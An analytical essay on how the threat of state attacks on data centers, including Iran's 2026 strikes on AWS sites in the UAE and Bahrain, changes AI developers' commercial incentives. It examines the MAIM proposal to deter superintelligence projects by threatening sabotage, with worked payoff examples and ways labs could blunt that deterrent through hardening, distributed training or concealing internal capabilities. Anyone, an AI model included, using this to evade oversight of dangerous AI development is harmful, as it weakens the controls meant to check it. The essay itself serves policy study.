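# How the Threat of State Attack Changes the Commercial Incentives of AI Developers

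## How a state attack could matter to a private AI developer

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They train these models and run them for paying customers in data centers, large buildings that house specialized chips and their power and cooling equipment. Spies and hackers have targeted data centers for years, but physical attacks by states are new. According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime before Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026. Egypt Independent reported that by August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region. By mid-October, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) had also reported attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

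The labs also compete with one another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that racing to be first can start a race to the bottom on safety. The danger of attack could weaken this competition by giving a developer a reason to attract less attention. It could also intensify the competition, or have no effect because someone else pays for the damage. The effect depends largely on who bears the loss and what provokes the attack.

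### Who bears the loss

Frontier labs seldom own the data centers their models run in. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the American securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from the filing that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centers and chips Anthropic uses.

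Ownership can split further. *Stabilized Assets*, by the insurance broker Lockton, notes that a data center's tenants will probably maintain their own servers, though a failure of the building's power or cooling can damage them. The chips may belong to yet another company. In an arrangement described by the news site Forkast, a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one set of assets, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, while the lenders rely on the credit of the chipmaker Broadcom rather than Anthropic's. Lenders have a large stake in the industry as a whole, with data center credit deals exceeding $178 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

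A strike on such a site would leave several parties with losses that few of them could pass on. Insurers mostly would not pay, because a typical policy excludes damage from acts of war. Amazon reportedly gave its customers about $150 million in credits after the March strikes, and Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* reports that Amazon's insurance did not cover the damage. The attacking state may owe nothing either. Channel Insider's *War-Driven Outages Put MSP Data Center Strategies at Risk* cites old legal precedents suggesting that a state need not always compensate owners for private property it destroys as an act of war. It also cites courts in places like Dubai that have called war a foreseeable risk in the region. A cloud provider there might therefore have to refund its customers even if its contracts contain a force majeure clause, which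 excuses a party when an extraordinary event prevents it from performing.

The host state, the country where the data center stands, can lose its reputation as a safe place to invest, a loss that is harder to price. Gulf governments spent heavily to build that reputation and attract American technology companies. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran designed its strikes to create hesitation about the United Arab Emirates' AI plans, but that the attempt failed. The strikes also affected ordinary residents, as banking apps stopped working across the country, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

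The lab has no building to lose, and if it keeps copies of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) at other sites, a fire does not destroy the model either. It does lose computing time. A refund from the cloud provider returns some rent but does not replace the money that the lab's own customers would have paid. Insurers sell contingent business interruption cover, which pays for losses that follow from damage to another company's property. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, predicts disputes over how direct a supplier must be before damage to its property counts. A lab would probably struggle to claim if a cloud provider, a landlord and a company set up to own the chips all stood between it and the burnt data hall. The insurer could also invoke the policy's war exclusion.

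### Why months can cost more than a building

In a commercial race, each developer moves faster than it otherwise would because rivals may take the market or the technical lead. Anthropic's accounts show why a lab might feel this pressure. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reported that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Yet Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in future years and must pay much of that however little it uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the full commitment at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn puts it at as much as $750 billion, partly because counts differ on whether to include chip leases. On any of these counts, the company needs its revenue to keep growing fast.

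Losing a large site could reduce a lab's revenue or delay its next model. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* records a contract for capacity in two clusters of SpaceX data centers at $1.25 billion a month. By Forlini's figures, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against computing costs of $5.6 billion, or a little over two dollars for each dollar of computing. At that average, losing both clusters would put about $2.6 billion of revenue at risk every month. The immediate loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic could keep serving paying customers by taking capacity from research. In the first half of the year, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion to serve customers. Diverting research capacity would then delay the next model.

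The same accounts show how a lag affects sales. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly 150 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) ties the slowdown to a period when the company's models compared less well with those of rivals. Some observers blame the season instead, and growth of 150 percent a quarter could not have lasted in any case. If revenue had stayed flat in the third quarter, Anthropic would have taken in $5.2 billion less. The Tony Blair Institute values the facilities that Iran's drone damaged at hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest AI campuses cost far more, but there too the owner pays most of the construction bill while the lab bears the delay.

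Labs have another reason to fear delay: if each model speeds up work on the next, a lab that falls three months behind may fall further behind. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI do the work of building better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

The commercial effect of an attack depends on how much it delays one lab relative to the others. An attack that set every lab back equally would cost them revenue but leave their order unchanged, while an attack on one lab's capacity would send customers to the others. If Anthropic were the victim, it would seek replacement chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in it and buy its products but also compete with it. The S-1 warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic's software gives it some protection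 by spreading its work across several providers and types of chip, but only as long as some provider has chips to spare.

### Preventive attacks and wartime strikes

States might attack a data center for two quite different reasons, and a developer's sensible response to one may be useless against the other.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a developer from reaching a capability that the attacker fears. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash from the American research institute RAND, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, could tempt states into war. According to RAND, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, such attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift of power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and believes that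 force is a cost-effective way to prevent this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned the idea of preventive attack into a proposal for deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they also give reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's program, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's best AIs were evidently improving themselves at an accelerating pace. This condition should interest any lab, because Anthropic has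 described a milder version of it to investors as its business plan.

A developer has some influence over whether this kind of attack happens. The attacker acts on a forecast of what the developer will soon build, so a developer that slows down, and can show that it has, gives the attacker less reason to strike. But a single company's influence may be small. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) quotes research which found that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. An attacker who thinks this way will watch the whole country, so one lab's pause will matter little if other labs there keep training. The threat of attack may also give developers a reason to hurry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that nobody can specify the threshold at which a state should attack, and that whichever side reaches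 superintelligence before being attacked can then prevent the attack.

In a wartime strike, the attacker chooses a data center for its nationality, economic value or present military use, regardless of what AI is being developed there. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a London defense institute, suggests that Iran might have picked Amazon's sites to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to damage or learn about systems that might support enemy forces, and to disrupt daily life. None of these motives depends on what a lab might invent next year, so the sites would have been just as attractive in March 2026 if every frontier lab had stopped its research the month before. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts a similar mix elsewhere, with some operations against data centers that serve armed forces and others against an enemy's economy.

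Slowing research does not protect against such a strike. Moving might help if the new site is beyond the attacker's reach, although the company would still have the same nationality. Hardening a site against attack, with blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling, burial or air defenses, can reduce the damage. Military use can make a data center a lawful target under certain conditions, but dropping a military customer protects a site only if the attacker can find out about it and cares. RUSI judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the sites it hit. *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* (Nhamo, 2026) argues that an attacker never has to prove which customer justified the strike, and that the defender cannot prove that none did.

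A state can have two motives for attacking an AI developer at once: to stop its research and to hurt an enemy in wartime. An American lab that trained its best model in a Gulf data center during a war with Iran would give Iran both motives. A useful test of whether the research motivated an attack is whether the attacker would still have struck if the lab had halted its research a month earlier.

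### What companies might do, and how one could tell

Companies can respond to the threat of state attack in at least seven ways, and they can combine several. Each response leaves evidence, but most of that evidence also has innocent explanations.

| Response | Evidence for it | What else could explain the same behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate | After a threat, a company cancels a site or sends new capacity out of the attacker's reach, and gives up cheap power or subsidies to do so | Power shortages, local opposition, export rules |
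| Harden | Spending on protection rises above the industry's usual level, most of all at the sites in danger | Crime, storms, customers who want fewer outages |
| Insure | A company buys separate war cover, or keeps it at a higher price | A lender's standard terms |
| Seek state protection | A company asks for air defense, official status as critical infrastructure, or public money for war losses | A wish for subsidies |
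| Align with a government | A lab takes on military work or accepts state conditions, and connects this with its own protection | Revenue, political pressure |
| Slow down | A lab postpones a training run or a release and gives the risk of attack as a reason | Safety tests, regulation, a shortage of chips |
| Carry on | A company acknowledges the threat, and its building and release plans stay as they were | Somebody else bears the loss |

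Hardening is the easiest to measure because a baseline exists. Dunton (2025) wrote in a report for the Security Industry Association that physical protection often receives 5 percent or less of a data center's construction budget, and less than 1 percent at some major companies. The association represents firms that sell such protection and want the figure to rise, so the estimate is rough. Still, if companies took the threat of missiles seriously, the share should rise well above 5 percent at sites within range.

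Relocation is easier to misread as a response to attack. Anthropic has begun to lease data centers through partners under a program called Anthropic Direct, a large change in where and how it gets computing power. According to Forlini, Anthropic says the program is meant to make it less dependent on suppliers that are also competitors and to bring long-term economic advantages. A change of site counts as a response to attack only when the timing, the geography or the company's own explanation supports that reading.

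State protection tends to come with conditions, and a company's willingness to accept them is some evidence of how much it fears an attack. A company whose facilities a government officially lists as vital, or "critical infrastructure", usually takes on duties as well as receiving help. RUSI asks what obligations foreign cloud companies should bear if a host state mandates physical protection for their buildings. The Carnegie Endowment's *Insurance for Cloud Services Resilience* (2022) reports a concern that some governments might demand access to cloud systems and their data in return for backstops, which are state promises to bear losses that private insurers will not cover. A company that asks for a backstop but refuses access probably wants cheaper insurance, while a company that grants access or changes its policies to suit a ministry has moved from seeking protection toward aligning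 with the state.

Attributing a slowdown to the threat of attack requires the strictest test, because labs postpone models for many reasons. Competition also gives them a strong motive not to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a refusal to slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Good evidence would therefore be a delay that reduced a lab's sales while its rivals kept going, together with a document that cites the threat of attack as the cause. A joint slowdown would be harder to interpret, since fear of attack would be one of several possible reasons.

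A developer that keeps to its release schedule despite the threat of attack may be indifferent to the threat or following a deliberate policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, without disrupting technological progress. A lab that followed this advice would release its models on the same dates as a lab that ignored the threat, and would differ only in its spending on protection and spare capacity.

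## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed MAIM, a regime in which states deter superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI labs, at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate the others, so its rivals would not wait for the project to succeed. They present MAIM as a description of how states will behave, with advice on keeping the standoff stable, and say they are not advocating attacks.

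In the United States, however, companies own these projects, so a threat from one government to another slows them only if it also changes what the companies do.

### What each step of the ladder would cost a company

The proposal arranges sabotage as an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps with a chance for the target to back down after each. The lowest step is espionage. Spies inside a lab's network can learn how close the lab is to a dangerous capability, and the same access may let them copy the model weights. The lab loses no computing time, but a competitor may cheaply get a model that the lab spent billions to develop.

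The next step is covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run or a data center's power supply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy. The lab then loses the work done since that copy. Some covert operations might look to the company like a lost planning vote rather than an attack. *AI Sovereignty* describes information operations that stir up local anger against data centers, or against the electricity and water projects that supply them.

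The more severe steps are open cyberattacks, then missile or drone strikes on data centers, and finally the threat of wider hostilities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, adds the assassination of leading AI researchers, which would make it hard for a lab to hire. Delaney expects more severe actions to be much less likely. A company therefore faces fairly likely attacks that would delay it by weeks and unlikely ones that could delay it by a year or more.

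Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large AI data centers in remote places, just as nuclear powers put missile silos far from large towns, a principle called "city avoidance". An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. The public gets these benefits, while the company gets a site that a hostile state can attack with less political risk. A lab might still choose a remote site for its cheap land and power, but it has no reason of its own to pay extra for one.

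Under the proposal, attackers would also spare data centers that only run consumer services. If they did, a lab could protect its current sales by serving customers from one set of buildings and training new models in another. An attack would then mainly delay its next model. This exemption would make the regime more humane, but it would also give the lab less to fear from an attack.

### Whose restraint the proposal needs

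MAIM depends on governments to hold back their own companies. In MIRI's account, each government limits AI development at home and threatens sabotage to make its rival do the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar scenario, "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries police themselves and keep their AI at a low level because they fear interference.

It is uncertain whether governments would do this. Delaney admits that independent companies make key decisions in the United States but treats the country as a single decision-maker, arguing that Washington would take a more active role once China began its sabotage. But deterrence is supposed to work before the first attack. MIRI raises the possibility that a government might instead let private firms proceed because it fears that any interference would hurt its chances of winning. Barnett and Scher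 add that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other, they might still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, says that most frontier AI companies are planning for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research fully autonomously. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." The commercial and military motives overlap closely, because the prospect of such an advantage could give investors a reason to buy shares and a rival state a reason to attack.

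If governments do not restrain the labs, the threat can work only by making each lab fear for its own data centers.

### An illustrative race between two labs

An example with invented numbers shows when that fear would change a lab's decision. Two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go slowly or fast. If they choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it has an 80 percent chance and its rival has 20 percent. Going fast lowers a lab's payoff by 10, through either spending or skipped safety work. An attack hits any fast lab with probability q and lowers its payoff by 60. The table gives one lab's expected payoff.

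| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slowly | 50 | 20 |
| Lab goes fast, no threat of attack | 70 | 40 |
| Lab goes fast, attack with probability q | 70 − 60q | 40 − 60q |

Without the threat, a lab gains 20 by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if the rival goes slowly, and 40 instead of 20 if the rival goes fast. Both labs therefore go fast and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had gone slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the premise that caution puts a lab at a disadvantage. It warns that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

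The threat changes the decision when q is greater than 1/3, because the expected loss, 60q, then exceeds the gain of 20. At q = 1/2, for example, a fast lab expects 40 against a slow rival and 10 against a fast one, so it does better to slow down in both cases. If both labs slow down, no attack takes place and each has 50, 10 more than in the unrestrained race, so in this example the labs would have reason to welcome a credible threat against them.

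In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a payoff table in which two rivals, typically nations, face the same payoffs. In their first version, a player gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then argue that winning the race may not bring domination, because rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project, and that racing raises the danger of losing control of the AI. These arguments lower the payoff to 3 for racing alone and 1 for mutual racing, so racing no longer beats restraint in every case. The change depends on what the players believe the prize is worth. A company that expects large sales from a better model may see no reason to lower its estimate, even if it never expected to dominate the world.

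So far, the example has assumed that slow labs face no danger. Suppose instead that a wartime enemy attacks data centers because they are American, and hits fast and slow labs with the same probability q. Every payoff falls by 60q, so going fast still gains 20, and both labs still go fast. To deter them, the probability of attack must be higher for fast labs than for slow ones by a difference of more than 1/3. If fast labs faced a probability of 1/2 and slow labs 1/4, the difference would be only 1/4, and labs would still go fast.

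Someone else may also bear part of the loss. If a state repays half of it, an attack costs the lab 30, and slowing down is the better choice only if q exceeds 2/3. If the state repays two thirds, an attack costs the lab 20, which only cancels the gain from speed even if the attack is certain to happen. With any larger repayment, the lab gains from speed even when it knows an attack is coming. A cloud provider that absorbs part of the loss has the same effect, so the common practice of renting data centers already weakens the deterrent.

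The size of the loss is also disputed. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a developer who halts loses the program, just as the victim of an attack does. Suppose, in the example, that an attack only reduces a fast lab's chances to those of the slow lab, after the fast lab has paid 10 for speed. Its payoff then drops by 30, from 70 to 40 or from 40 to 10, and the probability of attack needed to deter it is again 2/3. To deter a lab at a lower probability, the attacker must do more than undo the lab's progress, for instance by destroying equipment that the lab also needs to serve its customers.

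Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to race, since protecting a project takes resources away from research. In the example, the threat raises the cost of speed above 10. If that cost rose above 30, speed would no longer be profitable, even if no attack ever came.

Formal models cover parts of this situation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on the geopolitical race, finds that shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) comes closer to the position of a single company, because its defender chooses how much to spend on security before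 an attacker decides whether to strike. However, this model leaves out the pressure from a competing lab, which makes slowing down expensive in the example.

### Attacking only the leader

A state that fears one breakthrough may attack only the lab that seems closest to achieving it. In the example, a lab that goes fast alone is certain to lead, so its threshold remains 1/3. When both labs go fast, each leads half the time and faces only half the risk, so slowing down against a fast rival is better only if q exceeds 2/3. When q is between 1/3 and 2/3, each lab does best by copying the other, so if both go slowly or both go fast, neither has a reason to change course alone.

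Labs can also choose intermediate speeds. Suppose a lab can follow just behind a fast leader, pay the same 10 and win 40 percent of the time. The follower's expected payoff is 30, with no risk of attack, while the leader's is 50 − 60q. Once q exceeds 1/3, each lab would rather follow than lead. Slowing down substantially would bring only 20, so no lab does it. The labs all keep moving at nearly full speed, and each tries to make another look more advanced.

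Looking less advanced puts a lab at a disadvantage, since labs attract customers, staff and investors by showing how good their models are. A lab might therefore release its products as usual while keeping quiet about its strongest internal systems. That would make it harder for a rival state to tell which lab is leading.

Second place may also be worth less than the example assumes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the first developer of AGI comes to dominate every domain and the second gets almost nothing. A lab that believed this would take the risk of leading. In the same model, the follower also suffers the full damage if the leader loses control of its AI, so fear of that outcome is no reason to stay behind. Companies close behind the leader have done well in the AI market so far because customers can switch between AI models, but a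 lab that expects AI to automate its research soon may not count on that continuing.

To make following the leader unattractive, an attacker would have to threaten every lab that crosses some line. Most criticism of MAIM concerns whether anyone can draw such a line and detect who has crossed it.

### Seeing a dangerous project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion, in which AI conducts AI research autonomously, as the line at which a project would risk sabotage. MIRI doubts that outsiders could monitor this. AI already speeds up AI research, and each new model does somewhat more of the work, so there may be no clear point at which it stops assisting and starts working autonomously. A foreign intelligence service would also have to judge a model's abilities from a distance, when developers themselves struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do and can add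 abilities after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to notice and respond. They think a fleet of AIs that designs its successors would clearly justify disruption. Barnett and Scher give a more general condition, that a state must be able to detect and stop a project before it can secretly advance beyond the permitted level. They call the time this advance would take the breakout time, and consider its length uncertain. The Modern War Institute at West Point also questions the assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

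A state's mistakes matter to companies whether it overestimates a rival's AI project or underestimates it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They might then order sabotage of a harmless project. Arnold also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because better algorithms had let it use less hardware than they expected. A state that judged projects mainly by their chips could miss such an advance.

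Both kinds of error weaken the incentive to slow down. Suppose attackers hit 60 percent of fast labs and, by mistake, 30 percent of slow ones. The difference is 30 percentage points, just under the one third that the example requires, so both labs keep going fast even though a fast lab's risk of attack is nearly twice the original threshold.

A cautious lab could therefore gain from inspections that prove it is cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand such transparency, which would widen the difference in the risk of attack between slow and fast labs. But inspections could expose trade secrets, and Arnold notes that a state can use the same spying to monitor a rival's progress and to copy it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites earlier research by Armstrong and colleagues in which players who know too much about a rival's progress may cut their spending on safety to keep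 up. Inspections meant to prevent attacks could speed up the commercial race if the findings reached competing labs.

### Believing the threat

To be deterred, a company must also believe that a state would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the attacker would risk retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war, and Americans might think a Chinese warning is a bluff.

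Past sabotage offers companies little guidance. Barnett and Scher cite the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's program. All three targets were state-run military or nuclear programs, not private companies with customers in many countries.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless and, if so, a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks. The chance of both is 42 percent. Delaney also estimates a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, which leaves about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as proposed.

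These are one analyst's judgments about whole countries, and a single lab's risk could be much lower. Even so, they show that the incentive to slow down depends heavily on who bears the loss. If a fast lab faced a 42 percent risk and a slow lab none, the original example would favor slowing down. But if a state or a cloud provider covered half the loss, the threshold for slowing down would be 2/3, well above that risk.

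Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise line. They note that no state has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. They expect states to clarify their intentions through continuing talks and, if talks fail, through mild attacks that serve as warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is more explicit. It specifies "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence and allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, on the reasoning that clear incentives make the agreement more effective.

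An ambiguous threat is weaker for companies than for governments. Governments have intelligence services and diplomats to interpret it, while a lab would probably hear of it from its own government, which may prefer to play it down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if key stakeholders already believe in it, and that someone always fails to hear the message. Arnold counted at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models in 2025, and any of them could miss or dismiss the warning.

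If labs disagree about the risk of attack, the threat would also shift market share between them. Suppose one lab puts the risk at 1/2 and its rival puts it at 1/10. The first lab slows down because it expects 20 from going slowly and only 10 from going fast. The rival speeds up because it expects 64 from going fast. The first lab then loses customers to the lab that takes the danger less seriously, so a joint slowdown requires both labs to believe the threat.

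The host government may reduce the danger by making threats of its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to responses such as economic sanctions if a foreign state attacks its AI infrastructure or steals model weights. If these threats worked, they would protect the companies and, by lowering q, remove a reason for them to slow down.

### Spreading out the target

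Today's frontier models need very large data centers, which are easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja add that these data centers are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat, and that chip supply chains are fragile. They say that protecting a project against all these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that it would make a developer less competitive.

The critics expect AI projects to become harder to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could move training to another site after an attack, or spread it across many sites from the start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and progress in distributed training to eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without giant data centers, so they think deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to stop it for good. MIRI doubts that sabotage can reach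 enough of the hardware even now. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those within its reach. In war games that the essay's author has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept progressing, but more slowly.

A lab could escape the deterrent by paying to distribute its training, even if this only partly protected it from attack. At q = 1/2, both labs in the example slow down. If a lab could halve its loss from an attack by spreading its work over more sites, its expected loss would fall from 30 to 15, which is less than the 20 it gains from speed. It would then go fast again if spreading out cost less than 5.

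*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* reaches a related result for defenses against intrusion. Investing enough to make attacks unprofitable is the defender's best choice only if discovery or repair is cheap enough. At many intermediate costs, the defender does best to buy some protection and accept that attacks will continue. In one such case, the best investment cuts the system's expected time compromised from 0.5 to about 0.2 units, but the attacker still succeeds a third of the time. A lab that invests this way loses less to attacks, which gives it a reason to keep going in a commercial race.

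*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, acknowledges the problem and calls for states to preserve their ability to sabotage one another. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests states could agree to keep their computing centralized even when technology no longer requires it. Barnett and Scher discuss a ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without missiles, and that anyone who prefers the race should advise hardening and distributed training.

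A company's interests mostly favor hardening and distributed training. Its customers want reliable service, its investors want it to keep its secrets, and its competitors would exploit any weakness. Barnett and Scher describe the security that MAIM requires as strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to allow spying and sabotage by states. A lab would struggle to sell a service with that level of security to customers such as banks. The rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller recommend to the American government would suit companies better.

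Better cybersecurity also has a drawback for the lab that buys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A state might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed that the most dangerous model was being trained there. By protecting itself against frequent attacks that cause weeks of delay, the lab might therefore make a rare attack on its buildings more likely.

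## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in 2026

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026 arose from a conventional war, whereas MAIM concerns attacks that states might make to stop AI research. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the United States and Israel had begun a joint military campaign against Iran, and that Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. These included the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, where Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had data centers.

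AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) defines as clusters of one or more data centers. Zones have separate power and cooling, so a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The UAE and Bahrain regions each had three zones.

### The order of events

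The best evidence for the early dates is AWS's public outage log (AWS, 2026). AWS wrote there that objects struck a UAE data center at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE) on Sunday, March 1, and started a fire. RUSI puts the strikes before sunrise, perhaps because someone mistook AWS's Pacific time for local time.

At about ten the next morning, UAE time, a second zone there lost power, which left Amazon with one working zone out of three in the country. A zone in Bahrain also failed, and AWS began investigating the two failures three minutes apart. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the Bahrain notices, confirms that the trouble there began on March 2. A second round of attacks that day seems more likely than a single round on March 1, the date many accounts give for all the damage, although AWS's times show when services failed rather than when drones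 arrived. Later on March 2, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another strike had damaged a Bahrain facility from close by.

On March 3 AWS stopped updating the public log and began informing affected customers privately, so the dates of later attacks come from other sources. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported on March 24 that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region again. On April 2 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). AWS later confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April and that the whole region then became unavailable. Ynet's *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants* reported that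 the Guard also claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

On April 30, AWS posted its first public update in eight weeks, saying that the Bahrain region was unavailable and that repairs would take several months. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the update concerned the disruption that began in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. A CNN article that Egypt Independent carried in August mistakenly gives April 30 as the date of the first attack on the Bahrain site.

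The Guard attacked in Bahrain again on July 21, this time with cruise missiles, and again announced that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure. Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) noted that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States made no immediate comment. AWS's log has no entry for July, but satellite images showed extensive damage to the facility, according to Egypt Independent. CNN counted this as the second attack there, but it was at least the third on or near Amazon's Bahrain sites, after a near miss in March and a strike in April. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack had no apparent effect on Amazon's services because the company had long since moved its customers elsewhere.

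On September 15 AWS announced that some of the damage was permanent.

| Zone | What happened to it | AWS's position in September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, first zone | Strike and fire on March 1 | Cannot restore data that customers kept only in this zone |
| UAE, second zone | Lost power on March 2 | Still working on recovery |
| UAE, third zone | Ran normally at first, apart from services that relied on the other two | Still working on recovery |
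| Bahrain, first zone | Lost power on March 2 after a strike nearby | Cannot restore data that customers kept only in Bahrain |
| Bahrain, second zone | Failed in April | Same as above |

AWS said that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would give another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Iran's reasons

Early in the war, the Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to Egypt Independent. RUSI describes a list of "legitimate targets" that the Iranian news agency Tasnim published after the first strikes, which also included IBM and Oracle. Around the start of April, the Guard threatened 18 American technology firms. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* names Apple among them.

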